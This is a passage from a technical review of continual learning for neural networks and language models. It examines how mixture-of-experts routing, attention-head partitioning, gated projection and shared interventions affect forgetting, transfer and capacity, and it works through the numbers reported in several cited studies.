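| MH-MoE | 46.7 | −4.5 | 56.9 | −5.1 |

(The paper's formula for BWT has the opposite sign and divides by all eight tasks instead of seven. Neither affects the comparisons between methods.)

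MH-MoE's improvement on the small model is large, and it didn't come from learning less. Adding back the points lost to forgetting gives the average score right after training on each task, which is about 51 for both MH-MoE and O-LoRA and 49 for LoRAMoE. Most of MH-MoE's advantage over LoRAMoE therefore comes from forgetting less.

#### Matching the number of routes

In the table, LoRAMoE selects one of only four experts per layer. To test whether MH-MoE simply benefits from having more routes, Chen and colleagues gave LoRAMoE 26 experts, had it select five, and matched the total number of parameters. LoRAMoE's final score rose to 43.1 and its BWT to −9.3, compared with 46.7 and −4.5 for MH-MoE.

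The larger LoRAMoE closed more than half of the gap in final score but less than a third of the gap in forgetting. This is decent evidence that something besides the number of routes matters. However, almost all of the remaining difference in final score comes from one task, classifying central bank statements, on which MH-MoE scored 67.3 and LoRAMoE scored 40.5. On the other seven tasks, MH-MoE averaged 43.8 and LoRAMoE averaged 43.4.

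If both models learned the central bank task equally well, it would also account for at least two-thirds of the difference in BWT. Classification scores can collapse because a model starts writing its answers in the wrong form, as happened with capital letters in *SAME*. Chen and colleagues don't analyse the errors, so it's unclear whether that happened here.

They also repeated the comparison with three other task orders and report that MH-MoE had a higher final score than LoRAMoE and forgot less in all of them. In the second of these orders, MH-MoE's BWT was −9.6, compared with −18.3 for LoRAMoE. Its advantage doesn't seem to depend on one favourable order, although it forgot about twice as much in this order as in the standard one.

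#### The small gain at eight billion parameters

On Qwen3-8B, MH-MoE's BWT was 0.4 points better than LoRAMoE's and 0.3 points better than O-LoRA's. Chen and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs, so differences this small could easily be noise. MH-MoE's final score was 1.8 points above LoRAMoE's, but most of that comes from a gain of 11.7 points on one arithmetic task. That task was second to last in the training sequence, so only one later task could cause forgetting on it.

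The number of slices also affects the final score. In a separate test, it was 53.1 with two slices, 52.6 with four, 54.5 with eight and 56.9 with sixteen. The sixteen-slice score matches the Qwen3-8B result in the main comparison, which suggests that the comparison used the best of these settings. With eight slices, MH-MoE would have scored slightly below LoRAMoE.

MH-MoE removed 60% of LoRAMoE's forgetting on the small model but only 7% on the large one. The large model forgot less under every method except MH-MoE, which left less room for improvement, but this doesn't fully explain the smaller percentage. A router in the large model also receives one combined vector from many heads. If that were the main cause of forgetting in MoE transformers generally, routing the slices separately should have removed a larger share of the 5.5 points. Combining the heads may cause forgetting mainly in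 small models, or MH-MoE may help there for another reason.

The method needs little more computation or memory than LoRAMoE. With eight slices on Qwen3-8B, a training step took 1% longer and peak memory use was 4% higher.

### Private experts and shared programs

MH-MoE adds up expert outputs, while ProCL's heads blend blocks of weights, but the two are closer than this suggests. MH-MoE's experts are LoRA adapters, which are linear. For two slices,

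$$E_1h_1 + E_2h_2 = \begin{pmatrix}E_1 & E_2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}h_1\\h_2\end{pmatrix}$$

so the routers in effect assemble one matrix, and each chooses the columns that act on its own slice.

The important difference is that the slices have private experts, whereas ProCL's heads all draw on the same programs. Private experts rule out the swap of programs that caused interference in the ProCL counterexample. For one token from each task, and treating each expert as a single matrix, the interaction of the experts' gradients is

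$$\sum_m \beta_m\,(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h_m\cdot h'_m), \qquad \beta_m = \sum_j \alpha_{m,j}\,\alpha'_{m,j}$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and the primes mark the second task. No term pairs one slice with another. An inequality like the one in Proposition A.1 therefore holds for these gradients, with one gate overlap per slice.

MH-MoE also avoids two other problems that ProCL has. Each expert has its own pair of LoRA factors, so tasks that use separate experts share neither factor, and the routers stay in place after training. But as with any MoE layer, the bound is useful only if the gates separate the tasks and keep them separate.

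Private experts also distinguish this method from an earlier one with the same name and abbreviation. In *Multi-Head Mixture-of-Experts*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) multiply each token's vector by a learned matrix, split the result, and send all the pieces to one shared pool of experts. Another learned matrix merges the outputs. Because the pool is shared, two pieces can train the same expert, which brings back the cross-terms. Wu, Huang and colleagues aimed to use more of the experts during pre-training and didn't study forgetting. With 32 experts, perplexity on English text was 10.28, compared with 11.96 for a standard MoE model.

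*Multi-Head LatentMoE and Head Parallel* (2026) offers some evidence, from a related design, on whether the router's input is a bottleneck. It gave each router a separate learned vector used only for routing. This helped slightly early in pre-training, but the benefit then shrank. The experiment did not measure forgetting, so better routing inputs may still matter there.

### Training different attention heads for different tasks

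The methods so far route the attention layer's output vector. A more literal approach chooses which attention heads each task may change. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to language models trained by reinforcement learning on maths, coding and instruction following. The researchers ranked heads by the length of the loss gradient for each head's parameters. In their "top–bottom" scheme, the first task trains the highest-ranked half and the second task trains the rest.

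This gates only the updates, so the second task's edits can still affect the first task through heads that stay active for both. Shi and colleagues' Proposition 8 allows for this. Let $g_A$ be the length of task A's gradient on B's heads when training on B begins, and let $D$ be the total fall in B's loss. Under continuous gradient descent,

$$|\Delta L_A| \;\le\; \frac{g_A}{\tilde g_B}\,D + \frac{\beta_A}{2\,\tilde g_B^{\,2}}\,D^2$$

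Here $\tilde g_B$ is a weighted average of the length of B's gradient during training, and $\beta_A$ limits how fast A's gradient can grow along B's path. The proof bounds the gradient interaction at each moment by the product of the two gradients' lengths, then integrates. If $g_A = 0.1$, $\tilde g_B = 1$, $D = 0.5$ and $\beta_A = 2$, the first term is 0.05 and the curvature term is 0.25.

The first term may not vanish even if task A has converged, because A never trained B's heads and may still have a gradient on them. The top–bottom scheme therefore gives B the heads on which A's gradient is small. The curvature term is harder to control. At four checkpoints in one run from maths to instruction following, the quantity that $\beta_A$ has to bound varied from 2.7 to 82. The models were also trained with Adam, which the proposition doesn't cover.

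#### Separate heads or unimportant heads?

The most useful experiment trained the second task from the same checkpoint in two ways, using either the half of the heads already trained on the first task or the other half. The "round-robin" scheme alternates between the two tasks, assigning each its highest-ranked remaining head. The table shows how the first task's accuracy changed on held-out problems from the same source (or, for coding, on stricter tests of the same problems) and then on a different benchmark.

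| Model and tasks | Scheme | Separate heads | Reused heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, maths then coding | top–bottom | −1.7 / −0.4 | −8.6 / −8.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths then instructions | top–bottom | +0.7 / −1.2 | −3.8 / −4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding then instructions | top–bottom | −0.7 / +1.2 | −1.3 / −4.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths then instructions | round-robin | 0.0 / −0.4 | +0.8 / −2.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, coding then instructions | round-robin | −3.7 / −8.3 | 0.0 / −9.0 |

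Separate heads forgot less in every top–bottom comparison. Under round-robin, they did better on the different benchmark but worse on the first test. In the last row, they still lost 8.3 points on the different benchmark, so avoiding the first task's edits is not enough. Training the second task on heads to which the first is insensitive seems to matter more. Proposition 8 predicts this.

The low forgetting comes partly from learning less. In the top–bottom run from coding to instructions, coding accuracy fell by 0.7 points and accuracy on instructions rose by 3.2. When both tasks trained all the attention heads, coding fell by 10.3 and instructions rose by 10.4. Training the whole model with a learning rate one-third as high gave changes of −0.5 and +3.9, about the same trade-off on these tests without any separation. (On the different coding benchmark, top–bottom did better, with a gain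 of 1.2 points against a loss of 1.9.)

Shi and colleagues also reset the first task's heads to their original values after training on both tasks. In the top–bottom runs, this reduced accuracy on the first task by 4 to 17 points. Accuracy on the second task rose by 0.4 to 1.3 points on the first kind of test, but changed by −4.0 to +1.8 points on the different benchmarks. The second task therefore depended much less than the first on the first task's edits, though the effect was not always negligible. The reset does not measure forgetting, which occurs when the second task's edits disturb the first task.

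Their Proposition 9 gives a partial reason why heads might be easy to separate. It splits the Hessian into two parts and proves that one has no terms linking different heads, because the layer's output is a sum of one term from each head. The other part can link them, because the loss depends on that sum. In the earlier model that outputs $p + q$, the first part is zero, so all the interference comes from the second.

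#### Choosing a few heads for each task

Panos and colleagues apply a similar ranking to the image encoder of a vision-language model. For each new group of image classes, their method, LoRSU, trains the two heads with the largest gradients out of the 16 in each layer, together with selected feed-forward weights. It may select the same heads for different tasks. On traffic signs, with 50 training images per class, LoRSU's BWT was −0.5, compared with −10.3 for a LoRA adapter.

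Most of that improvement doesn't require selecting heads. SPU, an existing method that trains only selected feed-forward weights, had a BWT of −0.7. Panos and colleagues also compared ways of choosing heads on the same data:

| Heads trained | Gain on traffic signs | Change on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| two at random | 7.8 | −1.7 |
| all 16 | 9.1 | −0.9 |
| two with the largest gradients | 9.7 | −1.3 |

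Choosing heads by gradient helped the model learn, but training all 16 heads did slightly less damage to the other datasets. A large gradient on the new task identifies heads that are useful for it, but does not indicate whether old tasks need them too.

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) tests more directly whether two abilities use different heads. It fits a gate to each head of an already trained model. In one experiment, it looked for gates that would disable a model's ability to infer a task from examples while preserving its ability to follow written instructions, and then for gates that would do the reverse. It fitted the gates on five simple tasks, such as translating words, and tested them on a sixth, holding out each of the six in turn. The ability to follow instructions survived on three of the held-out tasks, and in the reverse case, the ability to infer a task from examples survived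 on four. Some abilities may therefore be separable by head, but the gates were fitted using examples of both abilities, which sequential fine-tuning doesn't allow.

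## What separation costs when tasks overlap

Even a well-trained router has three limits. Two tasks may need different answers to the same input, and a router that uses only the input can't tell them apart. When tasks have separate parameters, training on one can't improve another. A fixed-size model also has room for only so many separate tasks.

### When one input has two right answers

Suppose tasks A and B both consist of the single input 1, with label +1 in task A and −1 in task B. The router computes its gates from the input, so both tasks get the same gates and the same output $f$. With half the squared error as the loss, the total over both tasks is

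$$\tfrac12(f-1)^2 + \tfrac12(f+1)^2 = f^2 + 1$$

The best single prediction is therefore 0, with a loss of ½ on each task. Training on A and then on B does worse, ending at −1 with a loss of 2 on A and 0 on B. Protecting A completely gives the reverse, a loss of 0 on A and 2 on B. In a larger simulation in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, plain training raised A's loss by 13.94, while protecting A left B with 13.94 of loss that training could not remove.

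Störk calls the lowest achievable total the distortion floor and derives it for any two tasks. Let $p_A(x)$ and $p_B(x)$ be how often input $x$ occurs in each task, and $y_A(x)$ and $y_B(x)$ the right outputs. The best output at $x$ is the average of the two, weighted by frequency, and the loss that remains is

$$\text{floor} = \tfrac12\sum_x \frac{p_A(x)\,p_B(x)}{p_A(x)+p_B(x)}\,\big(y_A(x)-y_B(x)\big)^2$$

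In the example, the floor is ½ × ½ × 4 = 1. If only a tenth of each task's inputs had opposite labels in this way, it would be 0.1. Inputs that occur in only one task, or on which the tasks agree, add nothing. The floor holds for every architecture and training method, so replaying old examples can bring a model down to it but not below it.

A particular model may have a higher minimum, because it can't produce every function. For a linear output layer on frozen features, the removability condition implies that a weight change $\Delta$ leaves A's loss at its minimum exactly when $\Sigma_A\Delta = 0$, where $\Sigma_A$ is the matrix of A's average feature products from Störk's forgetting formula. This means that $\Delta$ doesn't change any output on A's inputs. The model can learn B perfectly without forgetting A if some solution for B differs from A's solution by such a change.

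This is impossible if both tasks use the same feature direction and their solutions disagree along it. With a single shared direction, a disagreement of $\delta$, and mean squared feature sizes $a$ and $b$, the minimum total loss is

$$\tfrac12\,\frac{ab}{a+b}\,\delta^2$$

(Störk's theorem has ¼ in place of ½. That is still a valid lower bound, but the proof supports the larger number.)

Störk also summarises the condition as requiring the two tasks' feature directions to be perpendicular, which is too strict. In the two-parameter model from earlier, the inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ aren't perpendicular, yet the weights $(1, -2)$ fit both tasks perfectly.

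#### What a task label changes

A task label at test time removes the floor. Once the label is part of the input, no input occurs in both tasks, so every product $p_A\,p_B$ is zero and the router can give the two tasks different gates. One of the main distinctions in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) is whether the model gets this label or has to infer it. The label is strictly necessary only when the algorithm needs context to know which task to solve (*Continuum*, 2021). If the inputs already identify the task, the floor is zero without the label.

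*Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) uses variants of a sequence-copying task whose inputs all come from the same distribution, so a model can't infer the task from the inputs alone. Even where inference is possible, the component that infers the task has to keep learning as tasks arrive, so it can forget too, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) points out. Router drift is one form of this problem.

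For a language model, an instruction in the prompt can serve as the task label, and ordinary text often needs no label. With cross-entropy loss, the floor per task is the average amount by which knowing the task, in addition to the input, would reduce the loss. In the example with opposite labels, that is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But a whole text can provide at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information about which of four sources it came from, so hiding the source adds at most that much to the loss over the entire text. In a 256-token text, that is about 0.005 nats per token.

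Störk estimated a similar limit, 0.0048 nats per token, for news, film reviews, encyclopedia articles and tweets. Two Pythia language models trained on these in sequence forgot 0.164 and 0.399 nats per token, so at least 97% of that forgetting was avoidable in principle. This result doesn't carry over to tasks with short answers. If two tasks use identical prompts but need different one-token answers, all the unavoidable loss falls on that token.

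### Blocking interference also blocks transfer

The bounds from routing limit helpful gradient interaction as much as harmful interaction. Projection methods have the same drawback if they remove every part of the new gradient that lies along old tasks' directions.

Störk's method, Interference-Gated Functional Allocation (IGFA), tries to keep the helpful part:

1. It stores the main feature directions that each earlier task used.
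2. When a new task arrives, it measures how similar the new task is to each old one.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, training may change the old task's directions freely. Otherwise IGFA removes the gradient's component along them.
4. It then adds the new task's directions to the store, and drops the least important ones if the store is full.

The threshold exists because sharing pools the tasks' data. Suppose we estimate a target vector of length 1 for each of two tasks from noisy examples, with an expected squared error of $v$ per task. Separate estimates have a total error of $2v$. Using their average for both tasks halves the error from noise but pulls each estimate towards the other task's target. If $s$ is the cosine between the targets, the total error becomes $v + (1-s)$, so sharing is better when $s > 1 - v$.

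In Störk's simulation, the break-even similarity was about 0.26. The simple calculation gives this value when $v = 0.74$, which is a lot of noise. With more data, $v$ shrinks and the break-even similarity moves towards 1, so 0.26 is specific to that simulation and isn't suitable as a general setting. Störk's experiments on real images used settings of 0.6 to 0.65.

The argument for sharing depends on whether the tasks' targets agree, but the gate in the main experiments compares only the directions of their input features. In the example with opposite labels, the features are identical, so this gate would allow full sharing and B would overwrite A. Störk tested this kind of case in a simulation where the inputs overlapped completely and the targets conflicted. The mean loss was 3.21 with the feature-based gate, 2.20 with a gate that compared targets after a quick fit to a few examples, and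 1.95 with a gate given the true similarity.

#### Gating compared with projection

Final accuracy (%) on sequences of image tasks, with a frozen feature extractor, was:

| Images | Plain training | Unconditional projection | IGFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| digits at five rotations | 71.4 | 68.4 | 77.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 79.5 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 93.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 |

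The rotated digits suit IGFA because the tasks have similar features and the same labels. IGFA scored 8.7 points higher than projection there and still forgot almost nothing, whereas plain training lost 16.3 points to forgetting. On CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, every similarity was below the threshold, so IGFA protected everything and behaved exactly like projection.

On ImageNet-R, IGFA's gain of 0.7 points over projection was consistent across five seeds. But plain training had higher accuracy than either method on all three of the larger collections. Plain training lost only 0.9 to 1.4 points to forgetting there, and protecting against forgetting reduced accuracy by more than that.

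Two tests with learned prompts on a frozen image model fit this pattern. When all tasks shared one output head, gating the updates raised accuracy from 41.6% to 73.3%. When each class had its own outputs, which already prevented interference there, accuracy was 91.7% with the gate and 92.6% without it, not a significant difference over five seeds. Gating seems to help only if there is interference to prevent. However, the first result comes from a single run. Both tests also compare gating with no protection, so they don't show that selective sharing is better than projecting everything.

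Language is harder for the feature-based gate because news, reviews and tweets share so much basic structure that their features overlap whether or not the tasks conflict. On GPT-2, with 400 training steps per domain, the gate mostly switched protection off, and forgetting was 1.20 nats, compared with 1.21 under plain training and 1.14 under projection.

Störk therefore tried a gate that uses the sign of the gradient interaction, measured on a few thousand stored tokens from each old domain. This is essentially GEM's rule. On Pythia-410M, with a constraint for every old domain, forgetting was 0.206 nats, compared with 0.319 for projection and 0.324 for plain training. The gated model also had the lowest final loss. The result held across three seeds and in a repeat of the experiment, which is decent evidence that keeping the sign is worthwhile on text, though it requires storing some old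 data.

### Sharing within groups of similar tasks

Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, apply the same idea to whole tasks: similar tasks share a module and dissimilar ones get their own. CRAFT freezes the language model and trains interventions, which are small edits to its hidden states. An intervention changes a hidden state $h$ to

$$h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

$R$ has eight perpendicular rows. The edit replaces the part of $h$ along those rows with $Wh + b$. CRAFT applies this edit to the first and last few tokens of the prompt, in every layer.

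When a task arrives, CRAFT trains a temporary intervention for 100 steps. It then compares the outputs with those of each existing shared intervention, on stored prompts from the tasks that use that shared intervention. If the closest shared intervention is within a distance of 0.7, the new task shares it. Otherwise, the task gets a new intervention.

To protect the tasks already in a group, CRAFT penalizes changes to the shared intervention's outputs while training on a new task, then merges only part of the resulting change to the intervention. If the outputs have moved by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of $k$, the merged share is $0.6/(0.6+k)$, which is a half at $k = 0.6$ and a quarter at $k = 1.8$. Each task also keeps a private part of the intervention, in the deepest layers, that later tasks never change.

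Because CRAFT compares outputs, it can separate tasks that an ordinary router can't. In the example with opposite labels, the 100 steps would move B's outputs away from A's, and B would probably get its own intervention. At test time, however, CRAFT has to identify the task from the prompt to load the right intervention, so the floor would return if the prompts were identical. On the TRACE benchmark, whose eight tasks have very different formats, CRAFT identified the task correctly for 510 of 512 single prompts.

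On TRACE with Llama-3.2-1B, using a single intervention for all tasks led to an average of 33.1 points of forgetting. Adding the penalty reduced this to 12.8 points, and the full method reduced it to 2.4. These results are good evidence that one intervention couldn't serve all these tasks, though the full method also adds the partial merge and the private components.

Hossen and colleagues compared shared and private storage on validation data, with two seeds:

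| Storage | Groups | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything shared within a group | 7 | 45.27 | 0.02 |
| deepest part private | 6 | 46.70 | 0.46 |
| private part removed at test time | 6 | 43.12 | 4.47 |

The average score rose by 1.4 points with private storage, and the trained model clearly depended on that storage. But the number of groups also changed, so private storage may not account for the whole gain.

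Varying CRAFT's distance threshold gives a better idea of what sharing is worth. At 0.3, CRAFT formed seven groups from eight tasks, which is nearly complete separation, and scored 45.4. At the default of 0.7 it formed six groups and scored 45.9, and at 1.0 it formed five and scored 42.0. Too much sharing lowered the score more than too little did. These are single runs, so the half-point advantage of the default over near-complete separation could easily be noise.

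Sharing saves storage. On a 15-task sequence, CRAFT stored 6.36 million parameters, compared with 15.73 million for one intervention per task. Sharing also produced some transfer, as accuracy on Chinese stance detection rose from 51% to 56% when a task about central bank statements joined its group. Accuracy then fell to 49% when a restaurant and business review task joined. The score on Python code completion fell from 42.9 to 19.3 over the sequence as other tasks joined its group.

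The distance measure may be part of the problem. When Hossen and colleagues forced pairs of tasks to share, the distance predicted the damage moderately well on one model (rank correlation 0.50) but not on Llama-3.2-1B (0.14).

### When separate subspaces run out

If each task needs $r$ directions of its own in a layer with $d$ dimensions, there is room for $d/r$ tasks. *SeqLoRA* (2026) states the same limit for adapters that each teach an image generator a new concept. In Störk's simulations with $r = 2$, the unavoidable loss was zero until the number of tasks reached $d/2$, and then began to rise.

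The limit may be reached after many tasks or only a few, depending on $r$. Telling two handwritten digits apart used about 2 of 300 feature dimensions, so 150 such tasks would fit. In Pythia-410M, 80% of the quantity that determines interference was spread over at least 285 of 1,024 dimensions, so at most three tasks of that size would fit. The choice of what to protect also matters. In an image model, *Energy-Structured Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning* (2026) found that the columns of the adapter weights spread evenly over the available directions, while the changes in outputs were concentrated in a few.

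#### Six tasks in four blocks

As tasks are added, a routed adapter usually runs out of unused blocks long before the layer runs out of unused directions. For example, six tasks that each need four rows need 24 in total, but a rank-16 adapter split into four blocks of four rows, as in ProCL, has only 16. The most even assignment puts two tasks in each of two blocks and one task in each of the other two, so two of the 15 pairs of tasks share a block. The average gate overlap between tasks is then 2/15, or about 0.13.

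Soft gates can't reduce this average if each task's gates sum to one. The total overlap is linear in any one task's gates, so moving all of that task's weight to the block the others use least never increases the total. Doing this for each task in turn puts every task in a single block, and the best such assignment has an average overlap of 0.13. With 15 tasks in four blocks, the minimum is 0.20 for any router.

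Sharing a block may be harmless if the tasks that share it don't conflict. There are 45 ways to pick two separate pairs from six tasks, and some may avoid conflict. But a router in sequential training has to assign each task to a block before later tasks arrive. If it gives each of the first four tasks its own block, even though two of them are similar, the fifth may conflict with every task it could join.

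The alternatives are to give each task fewer rows or to make the adapter bigger. With two rows per task, all six tasks would fit in 12 rows, if two rows are enough to learn each task. Adding two blocks would raise the rank to 24 and increase the parameter count by half. More blocks don't guarantee better results. ProCL did worse with sixteen programs than with four, and extra experts in the linear theory only lengthened exploration.

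#### Adding modules or reusing them

Khan (2026) proves an information-theoretic version of the limit in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*. If $T$ unrelated tasks each need $b$ nats of information from one shared representation, the representation must carry at least $Tb$ nats about the input. Related tasks need less, because several of them can use the same information.

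Khan also argues that groups of tasks should have separate representations when separation removes more interference than it loses in useful redundancy between groups. The equation for this condition omits any difference in how much the shared and separate representations capture about all the labels jointly, so it is exact only when that difference is zero.

To compare the options, Khan trained adapters for BERT on eight language tasks, with the same total rank for each design. Average scores, multiplied by 100, were:

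| Total rank | One shared adapter | One per group | One per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| 16 | 70.9 | 72.1 | 72.4 |
| 32 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 72.7 |
| 64 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 73.0 |

Grouping did slightly better at the smallest rank, where each task's own adapter had a rank of only 1. Separate adapters did better as the budget grew. This is consistent with reuse helping mainly when parameters are scarce, though the differences are small. The shared adapter barely improved with rank, so low rank probably wasn't its main problem. All the training was joint, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting.

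Rank mattered much more in Choi's (2026) *Beyond Endpoint Scores*, which used 4,739 changed facts in 24 monthly batches. One adapter trained each month on all the facts so far, which largely rules out forgetting for lack of old data. Its average accuracy on those facts was 84.6% at rank 8 and 97.9% at rank 72. The larger adapter did more damage to facts that hadn't changed, where accuracy fell from 73.9% to 68.2%. A competing method with adapters of rank 64 and 8 beat the small adapter and lost to the large one. Comparisons between shared and separate modules can therefore reverse if one side has too little capacity.

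Choi also tested O-LoRA, which pushes each new adapter towards directions that earlier ones don't use. It retained slightly less than plain sequential LoRA (64.4% compared with 65.7%). Its overlap with earlier tasks grew steadily from 0.002 to 0.048 over 22 months, which Choi considers consistent with growing pressure on the available space. But if the overlap measure is a sum over all earlier tasks, an overlap of about 0.002 with each would produce the same growth, even with plenty of space left.

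In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), O-LoRA again gave no significant improvement over plain LoRA, this time on images. The angle between tasks was about 60 degrees under both methods, so O-LoRA hadn't separated the tasks any further.

The space does fill up in a large collection of real adapters. *LoRASpace* (2026) measured 196 rank-16 adapters for layers about 1,024 dimensions wide, where 64 fully separate adapters would use every dimension. The first 64 each added about 11 new dimensions instead of 16, and later ones added only about one each. Together, the 196 adapters covered 79% of the width. They therefore reused many of the same directions well before the limited width made overlap unavoidable, even though no method was used to encourage sharing.

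Adding capacity helps only when the model lacks it. In one of Störk's simulations, increasing the number of features from 12 to 24 removed a loss that neither gating nor full replay could reduce. But when Pythia models were trained on all four text domains together, the remaining loss was about the same with adapters of rank 2, 8 and 32.
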